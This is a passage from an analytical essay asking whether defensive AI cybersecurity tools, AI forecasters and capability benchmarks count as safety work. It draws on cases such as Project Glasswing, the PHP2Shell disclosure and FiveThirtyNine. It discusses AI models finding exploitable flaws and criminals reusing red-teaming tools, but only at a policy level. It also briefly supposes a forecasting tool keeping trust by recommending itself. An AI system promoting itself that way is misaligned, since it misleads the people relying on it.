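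Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called a related idea "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and in *My techno-optimism* (2023) the "d" could mean defensive, decentralization or differential. Fortune (2023) reported that Buterin wrote the essay in response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agreed that delaying technology usually does a lot of harm, but thought AI was different enough to need unusual care. He wanted faster progress in protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation.

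He also made the political argument that people have less need of a strong ruler to keep them safe if defence is easy. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he contrasted island powers, which could value freedom and trade because the sea protected them, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. A year after the essay, in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) described the aim as defensive acceleration that is decentralised and democratic as well as differential. He conceded that faster defence might not be enough if superintelligence was only a few years away, and discussed legal liability for harm done with AI and, as a last resort, a temporary worldwide cut in computing power.

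In cybersecurity, decentralised and differential acceleration conflict. Defenders get a head start only if somebody keeps the tool from everyone else, and so far that has mostly been the company that built it.

### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something the software's makers did not intend. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. Attackers and maintainers both have to find the flaw first, but an attacker then needs only one working exploit, while maintainers have to patch every flaw without breaking anything else and get the patches onto other people's machines.

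Optimists expect defenders to win in the end, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a good enough model will let its makers remove them all. A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose that attackers and defenders have equally good AI, that each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and that defenders repair a share q of what they find in time. The share of flaws that attackers can use is then

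E = p(1 − qp).

If defenders repair everything they find (q = 1), better AI at first makes matters worse. E rises from 0.16 at p = 0.2 to 0.25 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero as p approaches 1. If they repair only 40% of what they find, E keeps rising, from 0.18 at p = 0.2 to 0.40 at p = 0.5 and 0.60 at p = 1. E peaks at p = 1/(2q), so when defenders repair less than half of what they find, any improvement in AI that both sides share helps the attackers. The model leaves out new software, which developers can check before release. It also assumes that both sides get the AI on the same day, which some companies are trying to change by offering defenders early access.

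### What the companies trained and who got it first

Anthropic has at least once trained a model specifically for defence. Its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding flaws in code, patching them and testing for weaknesses in simulated infrastructure. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favours offence, such as advanced exploitation or writing malware.

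The skills were less clearly separated in the results. Cybench is a set of tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise breaking into systems. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of them within ten attempts, about twice the 35.9% solved by Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025. Anthropic reported no comparison with a version trained without the security work, so much of this gain may be general progress. Repair was harder, and Claude judged 15% of its own patches equivalent to human ones, although that figure misses correct patches that work differently.

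By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown serious flaws in open-source software. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the testers gave the model ordinary analysis tools but no specific instructions. Two months later, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the model's security skill to its strong coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* adds that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks.

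Anthropic considered its safeguards too weak for a general release. It first gave the model to large companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in June, which had to meet security requirements. In October it replaced this arrangement with a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access.

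The defensive part of Project Glasswing was how Anthropic distributed the model. By the company's own account, the model's abilities came from capability work. Anthropic argues that other developers will soon have similar models, possibly without safeguards, and that defenders should therefore start early. This is a good reason to restrict a model that already exists, but a weaker reason to build one, because Anthropic's own progress helps bring such models closer.

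OpenAI went further and trained the skill directly, describing GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model trained to identify software vulnerabilities. It released the model to paying users straight away and offered verified defenders looser restrictions. Later that year, its Daybreak programme gave defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the website Anti-Abuse (2026). Google's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, is an agent built on Gemini models that both finds flaws and writes patches. Google at first ran it in-house and had people review the patches before sending them to open-source projects. It sent 72 patches in the first six months. Of these arrangements, Google's had the clearest claim to a defensive label, because maintainers received a fix with each reported flaw and outsiders did not get the tool.

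### How a head start can fail

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI audit finds 100 flaws in widely used software and defenders have 30 days before attackers learn of them. Maintainers patch at a steady pace and fix 80 in that time. Suppose also that without the audit, attackers would have found and used 30 of the 100 themselves. Finally, make the pessimistic assumption that attackers can use every flaw still unpatched after the 30 days.

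| Invented case | Patched in time | Left open | Compared with no audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, 80% patched | 80 | 20 | 10 fewer usable flaws |
| 30 days, 40% patched | 40 | 60 | 30 more |
| Same pace as the first case, but word leaks on day 10 | 27 | 73 | 43 more |

The audit helps only if maintainers patch more than 70 flaws before attackers learn of them. At the original pace they pass that number on day 27, so a leak even a few days early would undo the benefit. Users must also install the patches. If maintainers publish 80 patches but only half of users install them, the protection is about the same as if everyone had installed 40.

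The result also depends heavily on the guess that attackers would have found 30 of the flaws anyway. If they were about to get an equally good model and would have found 90, the audit would reduce harm in all three cases, including the leak. People who expect such models to spread quickly therefore have reason to support large audits even when patching is slow, while those who think attackers would have missed most of the flaws have reason to want fewer reports, at a pace maintainers can handle.

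Patching has so far been much slower than in the favourable case. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that most reports were still within the usual 90 days before publication, and that it had probably missed some unannounced patches. It said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure makes patching look faster than it is unless it accounts for flaws not yet patched.

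*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 disclosures and 629 patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months. Silent repairs would raise that figure, and some of the reports that Anthropic passed on unchecked, at the maintainers' request, may have been mistaken. Still, the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

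Organisations that repair their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference arose because these companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers.

### The PHP flaws

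PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a server. The flaws had existed for more than a decade, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026).

Human developers had seen the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, during repairs that followed an outside audit. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why they did not fix it. Each possible repair risked breaking existing software or creating new problems, the security team made decisions by consensus, and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw for a serious attack. Work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

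On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation immediately made the repair its top priority.

This complicates the line that Anthropic drew when it trained Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers put off fixing the weakness because they had other problems that were clearly dangerous. They acted once somebody had proved that it was exploitable, which takes offensive skill. A model that can find flaws but not demonstrate them may add to the reports that maintainers put off. The PHP team had already worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or irreproducible reports since July, and it was using OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reports and exploits.

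Defenders then had about ten weeks and used them well. PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the packages people install, so patches reach servers more slowly than browser updates reach users. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that the team gave these distributors the patch early and helped firewall companies prepare rules to protect unpatched sites. OpenAI and the security company Wiz contacted large cloud hosts.

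On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online. The next day the software supplier Chainguard published repaired versions more than six hours before the coordinated release. Its chief executive said that reports of exploits justified releasing them early. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports did not hold up. Barnes added that an early patch can expose everyone who does not yet have it, because AI has made it faster to work out a flaw from its repair. However, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches.

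Operators spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patch and whether it had worked. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, and Whittaker considered mass hacks largely averted. But a related flaw reopened the same attack path a month later, according to Arghire (2026) in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

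By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction. A quiet aftermath could mean either that the defence worked or that the danger was exaggerated. One way to tell would be to check servers that nobody patched or shielded. If attackers broke into many of them, the emergency work protected the rest, but if attackers mostly left them alone, the flaws were harder to use than people feared. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, said that several exploits circulating on social media worked only against a specially modified installation, which gives some support to the second possibility.

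Even so, the PHP audit probably did more good than harm. The flaw was real, the developers had known about its cause for two years, and two teams using AI found that cause on the same day, so an attacker with a similar model might well have found it next. The leak came at the end of the head start, when the repair was ready. If it had come in August, attackers would have known of a serious flaw with no patch.

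### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

PHP's defenders were protecting against a newly discovered flaw, but most of the AI-assisted attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw that autumn exploited no new weaknesses. On 24 November the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used automated tools together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC thought good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

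Many of these tools began as software for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems and find weaknesses. Their makers built them for defence, and the work could have qualified as safety work under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition if it aimed to prevent harm from AI. But anyone could use the tools to attack other people's systems, and criminals did. Resale also weakens staged access, because a company can restrict a model to approved customers and still lose control of who uses it.

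The attacks also show that finding software flaws is a limited defence, because a software maker cannot patch a forgotten password or an unprotected connection. Programmes such as Glasswing may have prevented other attacks, but they could have done little about these.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, predicted in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his reasons. Automated systems do well when success is clear, and an attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, but a defender often cannot tell whether a defence has. Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each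 step.

Chismon was writing about the use of AI, but his first reason probably applies to training as well. Reinforcement learning works best when results can be checked automatically, and it is easier to check whether an exploit works than whether a patch preserves everything a program is supposed to do. Companies that train for general coding ability may therefore unintentionally improve offence sooner than repair.

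Some evidence favours defenders. In early November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, noted that developers had in one month patched more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the increase in discoveries. This is compatible with the later report, because attackers can become busier without using the newly found flaws. Exploitation may also rise later. The agency's next warning, on 1 December, was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

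### When is the defensive label earned?

A developer that calls a flaw-finding model defensive should be able to show that defenders got it first, for long enough to matter. The head start ends when attackers can get comparable ability from any source, including a rival's open model or a reseller, so the developer cannot set its length alone. The order in which defenders get access also matters. It is fair to put large technology companies near the front because billions of people use their software, but they also have the most staff to find flaws without help. Small open-source projects have more to gain from early access, if they can act on what they learn.

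That requires patching capacity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and $4 million in donations to organisations that support open-source software. Comparing the two sums is a little unfair, since partners pay their own engineers to make repairs. But Anthropic said in its May update that verification and patching were the bottleneck, and most of the money went to finding flaws, which was no longer the scarce step. The PHP Foundation could assign several people to its flaws full time only because it had the funds to pay them. A programme that limits its reports to what maintainers can handle, or supplies tested patches with them, has a better claim to be defensive than one that reports as many flaws as it can find.

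The benefit to defenders also has to be measured, and the number of flaws found is a poor measure of it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the project a fantastic public-relations move. He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Patrick Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had not updated its public ledger of disclosures from May until the project was nearly five months old. There are good reasons to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, but they do not apply to totals, dates or the share of users who have installed a patch.

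Better evidence would come from comparing audited software with similar software that was not audited. No company can audit everything at once, so a company could choose at random which of several equally important projects to audit first, then count successful attacks on both groups over the following year. Fewer attacks on the audited projects would show that the programme had a benefit, which a count of the flaws it found cannot show. The comparison would still not measure any harm from building the model sooner, because attackers with a similar model could target both groups.

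## Are AI forecasters and truth-seeking tools safety work?

Defensive tools protect against dangers people already recognise. Some safety researchers also want AI to help institutions recognise dangers earlier. An AI forecaster estimates the probability of a future event, such as one country attacking another this year. Related tools check facts, test arguments or look for mistakes in a plan. People in the field call this work "AI for epistemics", from the philosophical word for matters of knowledge. But the understanding of the world that a good forecaster needs is also useful for trading, persuasion and AI research.

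### The case for building them early

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the case at length. It argues that people handle new problems better when they see them coming. Good forecasts of new technologies would give governments time to prepare, and if rivals trusted the same forecaster, their expectations could move closer together. Companies will eventually build many such tools, but those with few paying customers may come months or years late. When AI is advancing quickly, building a tool even slightly sooner could mean that a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses.

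The proposal also has practical appeal because delaying a dangerous technology often requires many parties to agree, whereas one team can collect data, design a benchmark or write software around an existing model without asking anyone. Forethought wanted about 30% of the people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) to focus on such applications. Conjecture had seen this freedom as a hazard, because a group that misjudges the effects of its work can also go ahead alone.

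An earlier essay, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), explains why these tools might help safety more than they help AI in general. Its writer thinks that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes, because almost nobody powerful wants a takeover but many underestimate the chance of one. The writer's estimate of the risk would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about it. The essay distinguishes understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from building technology (coding, AI research, biology, robotics), and suggests advancing the first faster than the second. The two may need different methods, since builders usually get quicker feedback and can rely on more precise mathematics. The writer acknowledges exceptions and is not confident that this shift would reduce risk.

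The essay also advises against work that industry will do anyway, which may include building forecasting tools. Forethought's later article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, judges that investors probably have enough interest in these tools already. Forethought's argument therefore now supports neglected work that helps forecasting more than it supports building another forecaster. One example from the article is training models only on text from before a certain date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on past events whose outcomes the models do not know.

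Forethought lists several ways the tools could do harm. They could lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing, especially on questions with no answer to check against. A mediocre tool that wins trust early could keep it by recommending itself. Whoever has the best tools could use better information to gain money or political power and stay ahead. Ordinary users could lose the habit of thinking critically. Forethought worries less about undetected error in forecasting, because events eventually show who was right. That protection is weak for forecasts that reach decades ahead.

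### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) quoted the forecaster Nate Silver's guess that superhuman AI forecasting was 15 or 20 years away, and presented their bot as already superhuman. They hoped it would help policymakers make less biased decisions and estimate risks that only experts could foresee, such as China stealing OpenAI's model weights. They also hoped such bots would quickly be built into frontier AI models.

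The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o rather than training a new model, and wrote a long prompt instructing it to behave like an AI that is superhuman at forecasting. Given a question, the model searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the key facts and listed reasons for and against the event. It then weighed those reasons, adjusted for the news media's bias towards bad and sensational stories, and did a final check before giving a probability.

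Phan and colleagues backtested the bot, meaning they tested it on past events whose outcomes were already known. They used 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that publishes and combines people's forecasts. The team believed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, before the events, and it restricted the bot to older articles. The bot scored 87.7% for accuracy, give or take 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd scored 87.0%. The team argued that a bot that matches the crowd is superhuman, because a crowd of experienced forecasters beats most individuals.

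Backtesting works only if the bot can't see what happened. On LessWrong, a critic tried one of the announcement's examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024, and limited Google results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022, but its publisher had updated it in April 2024 to cover the events in question. The critic later found that the bot's code did check for the date a page was last updated, though web pages don't always record this date reliably.

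Search rankings can also leak the outcome, and this leak is harder to prevent. After an attack, old articles that predicted it attract more readers and links, so they may rise in the search results while articles that dismissed the idea sink. A bot can then pick up a hint about the outcome even if every article it reads was written before the attack.

Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, found a problem with the model too. GPT-4o knew that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which happened in late October 2023 and was the subject of a Metaculus question in the data. Halawi then ran the bot on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023, and compared Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of

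(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, so the bot had only about half of the crowd's advantage over the person who always says 50%. This was an informal check, and one reader wanted somebody else to repeat it before trusting it.

Even in the original test, the bot did less well than the announcement suggested. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, the bot's Brier score on the 177 questions was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The score improved to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, a correction for systematic over- or underconfidence that the team did not apply to the crowd's forecasts.

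Users soon found strange answers. The bot gave a 15% chance that two Californian teams would meet in the basketball finals, although the teams it discussed play in the same half of the league and cannot both get there. Two weeks before Jimmy Carter's hundredth birthday, it gave him a 35% chance of reaching it, compared with 95% on the prediction site Manifold. Phan and colleagues had warned that the bot answered invalid questions and did badly on near-term events, so these examples mostly confirm weaknesses they had admitted. A more damaging example is that the bot put the chance that Iran would have nuclear weapons before 2030 at 35%, but before 2040 at only 30%. A country could give its weapons up, but a user who asked whether Iran would *ever* have possessed them by a given date got much the same pattern, and that probability cannot fall as the date moves later.

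Phan and colleagues had written that by "superhuman" they meant roughly crowd-level accuracy, not superiority in every respect. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if they entered the bot in its live tournament, where the answers don't exist yet and so can't leak. By then the claim had spread widely. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, from the rival forecasting company FutureSearch, reported that one Twitter thread about it got more than half a million views within two days.

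FiveThirtyNine probably did little to raise general capabilities, since it was a prompt for a model that anyone could already use. Its benefit to safety is in doubt. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had written that researchers who claim a differential improvement in safety should demonstrate it empirically. The test on 177 questions measured how well the bot predicted events, but it gave no evidence that using the bot would let an institution avoid a disaster.

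### AI forecasters against human experts

Two years later, the claim of expert-level forecasting is much more plausible and rests on better tests. ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet and compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, put the best model's Brier score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081 (lower is better) in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. It expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were the group most optimistic about progress in automated forecasting in a survey published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, somewhat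 later than the institute's projection.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which combines several models and searches for current news, led the table. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%, so parity is possible but less well supported.

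The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment, which has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

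Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's current price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying the price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The best humans and the best AI may therefore score about the same on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

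When Metaculus compared fresh human forecasts with AI ones, its team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in four quarterly tournaments up to mid-2025, although chance could explain one of those wins. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026, and that a simple projection suggested bots with no special engineering would catch up around June 2027. Specially built systems are further along. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen took third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander thought the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart, with the bots perhaps slightly better in finance.

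Together, these results put the best AI systems roughly level with individual experts on questions that resolve within months, though probably not ahead of a team of experts. Metaculus found that the choice of underlying model mattered most in its first four tournaments. Once nearly everyone used a leading model, the best extra software for searching, checking and combining forecasts improved results about as much as nine months of general AI progress. Developers who specialise in forecasting are therefore mostly making a general capability available somewhat sooner. This limits both the harm and the good they can do, and the safety case depends on whether anyone makes an important decision better during those months.

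### A general fuel

Companies that sell AI forecasts have found that markets are the easiest way to earn money from customers. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, where people bet on future events, and FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both companies were reporting their own success, but the claims are plausible, because Preseen's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance tournament. FutureSearch sells individual forecasts too. Alexander paid $8 to ask whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, and five minutes later he got an answer of 7%, with 212 sources.

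Alexander expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters how an advertisement would change a candidate's chances, which would make forecasting a tool of persuasion. The same skill could speed up AI research. Social scientists have begun to use forecasts of experimental results to plan studies. An AI company could use similar forecasts to avoid training runs that are likely to fail, much as OpenAI used scaling laws to justify GPT-3. Capability researchers far outnumber safety researchers, so they would probably get more of the benefit.

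A commenter on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a widely discussed post from April 2026, asked whether forecasting favours people who are trying to do good. The commenter's impression was that it is "a general fuel" whose effects depend on who knows what. Supporters have conceded part of this. *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting*, by Ozzie Gooen, who has long worked on forecasting tools, lists among the risks that it could speed up AI capabilities without matching progress in safety and that it could help malicious actors.

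Another supporter has argued that the harm is self-limiting, because well-meaning developers can use their forecaster to predict whether a better one would do harm, and stop if it would. This restrains only developers willing to stop, and it assumes that the forecaster is reliable on an unusual, long-range question about the effects of AI, a kind of question on which nobody has tested it much.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

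Hendrycks and Woodside separated what safety needs from what any user would want by dividing truthfulness into accuracy (having correct beliefs about the world), calibration (expressing the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting the beliefs one actually has). They counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. They warned that an AI that pursued truth as far as possible would be a general research system, which people would probably use to advance capabilities. They also thought better forecasting could help the world anticipate or avoid wars and other crises. These views are compatible because work on a capability can help safety without advancing safety more than it advances capabilities.

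Calibration is different from accuracy. For example, suppose that half of 100 events will happen, and a forecaster sorts them into 50 likely ones and 50 unlikely ones.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given to the two groups | Share of each group that happens | Events on the right side of 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 70 | 0.25 |
| Recalibrated | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 70 | 0.21 |
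| Better informed | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 90 | 0.09 |

Recalibrating the overconfident forecaster gives it no new information about the events, but users can now take its probabilities at face value. Platt scaling does this with a simple formula fitted to past forecasts. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, the Brier score improved by 0.016, about as much as ForecastBench's models were gaining in a year. A developer that reported calibration gains separately, at equal accuracy, would have evidence of a benefit that did not come from a more capable model. A falling Brier score is weaker evidence because it combines calibration with accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores track general capability, as do scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

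Even calibration is not purely a safety property, since a trader needs it to decide how much to stake. Institutions that want to foresee disasters also need accuracy. A forecaster that gave each of the 100 events a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not warn anyone which events were likely to happen. Developers therefore cannot defend a forecaster as safety work on calibration alone.

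Honesty is harder to measure because outsiders cannot easily see what a model "believes", but they can look for signs of dishonesty. Forethought suggests checking whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with it. Researchers could also measure whether an AI is better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. A tool that widened this gap would favour truth in a way that higher accuracy alone does not, because better information can also help a propagandist mislead people.

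### Do institutions act on forecasts?

If accuracy helps everyone, the case for counting forecasting tools as safety work depends on who uses them. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and reports no proof that it had led to better decisions on anything that mattered. Its writer was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and had gained money and status from forecasting.

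Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, declared his interest and replied that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national-security officials, but that most details were confidential. A forecaster from the Swift Centre, which advises organisations, said it was helping a British minister's team with a central policy. One commenter did give a concrete example of risk management, though on a small scale. He had used market odds on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating his organisation's conference venue and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there.

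In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, another critic said that little would remain of Rosenberg's reply without its arguments about AI. The critic concluded that funders should perhaps treat such forecasting as a branch of AI safety and make it compete with everything else in that budget. Rosenberg broadly agreed with the comparison. He said that most of the institute's funding had gone to AI-related projects, and described "AI measurement" as a field that supports policy and technical safety work. This is a reasonable argument for counting forecasting as safety work, but it means forecasting has to meet a higher standard than accuracy, because other safety projects often have a more direct effect.

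People who have tried to meet that standard report mixed results. One commenter who had spent two years building a forecasting platform concluded that it did little for alignment. Another team with a grant to forecast questions for important research found it hard to write questions that were both clear enough to score and relevant to the main disputes in AI governance. Its best forecasters also had little time. *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting* identifies the same two obstacles to influencing decisions, too few important questions and too few people with a reason to spend time on them.

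AI removes much of the shortage of time. An official can now ask a hundred narrow questions for less than the cost of a few hours with experts, and Rosenberg expects forecasts to become more than a hundred times cheaper. AI does less to make people willing to listen to the forecasts. When Alexander asked about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's 2.2%. Alexander, whose own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, stayed hopeful, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved reliable.

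He may have been right to do so. Rosenberg acknowledges that superforecasters and typical experts have often underestimated AI progress, and AI forecasters don't yet have a long record of doing better on such questions. But his reaction shows why access to a forecaster is poor evidence of benefit. A better test would be for an agency that manages pandemics, cyberattacks or AI risk to write down its plans before and after seeing a forecast. Over many decisions, this would show how often forecasts change plans, and later events would help show whether the changes were improvements. Sales records would also help, because if trading firms buy most of the forecasts and such agencies buy few, the developers' nine-month head start has been used mainly for trading.

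## Do capability tests speed up what they measure?

People need to know what AI can do now before they can foresee what it will do. Researchers measure current abilities with capability tests, or benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Several AI companies have promised to add safeguards once a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Some laws also rely on testing, and philanthropic funders have paid for tests of AI agents as part of their safety programmes. But a good test of an ability also contains most of what an engineer needs to train a model to have that ability.

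### From test to training

SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks that university researchers published in 2023, is a good example. Each task comes from a fault in open-source software that somebody has since repaired. The model gets a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, which it has to edit. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model cannot see. The first group fails on the old code and passes only if the fault is gone, and the second checks that the edit has broken nothing else. SWE-bench therefore supplies a task, a working environment and an automatic grader.

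Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 models, needs the same three things. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, the mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) counts this kind of training among the main reasons why AI recently became so good at mathematics. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, has the model make n attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the weight

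Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where rᵢ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and sd is the standard deviation. Attempts with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, there is no difference to learn from. A model that passes with probability p produces a mixture of passes and failures with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

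In 16 attempts, the chance of at least one pass is less than 2% for a model that passes one time in a thousand, 28% for one that passes one time in fifty, and almost 100% for one that passes half the time. A very hard test is therefore nearly useless for training when it first appears, and becomes useful once models begin to pass it.

Benchmarks more often speed up capabilities indirectly than by serving as training data. A published benchmark first gives companies a score to compare and advertise. Engineers then run the test on unfinished models to decide which training methods to keep. Finally, someone builds thousands of new tasks with the same format and kind of grader. Companies have little reason to train directly on a famous benchmark, because it usually has only a few hundred tasks and training on them would make the scores meaningless.

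SWE-bench went through all of these steps. In December 2024, another group released SWE-Gym, with 2,438 training tasks in the same style. Models trained on successful attempts at these tasks improved by up to 19 percentage points on two versions of SWE-bench. This is some of the clearest evidence that the design of a test can help produce the ability it measures. However, the design came from a university, and a safety team then improved it.

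### Tests built to track danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy on catastrophic risks. One risk it tracked in 2024 was that a model could act on its own, and the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" level of that risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tasks in the original SWE-bench were vague or impossible, so the test made models look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than they were. OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 tasks, rejected 68% of them and published 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version and 16% on the old one.

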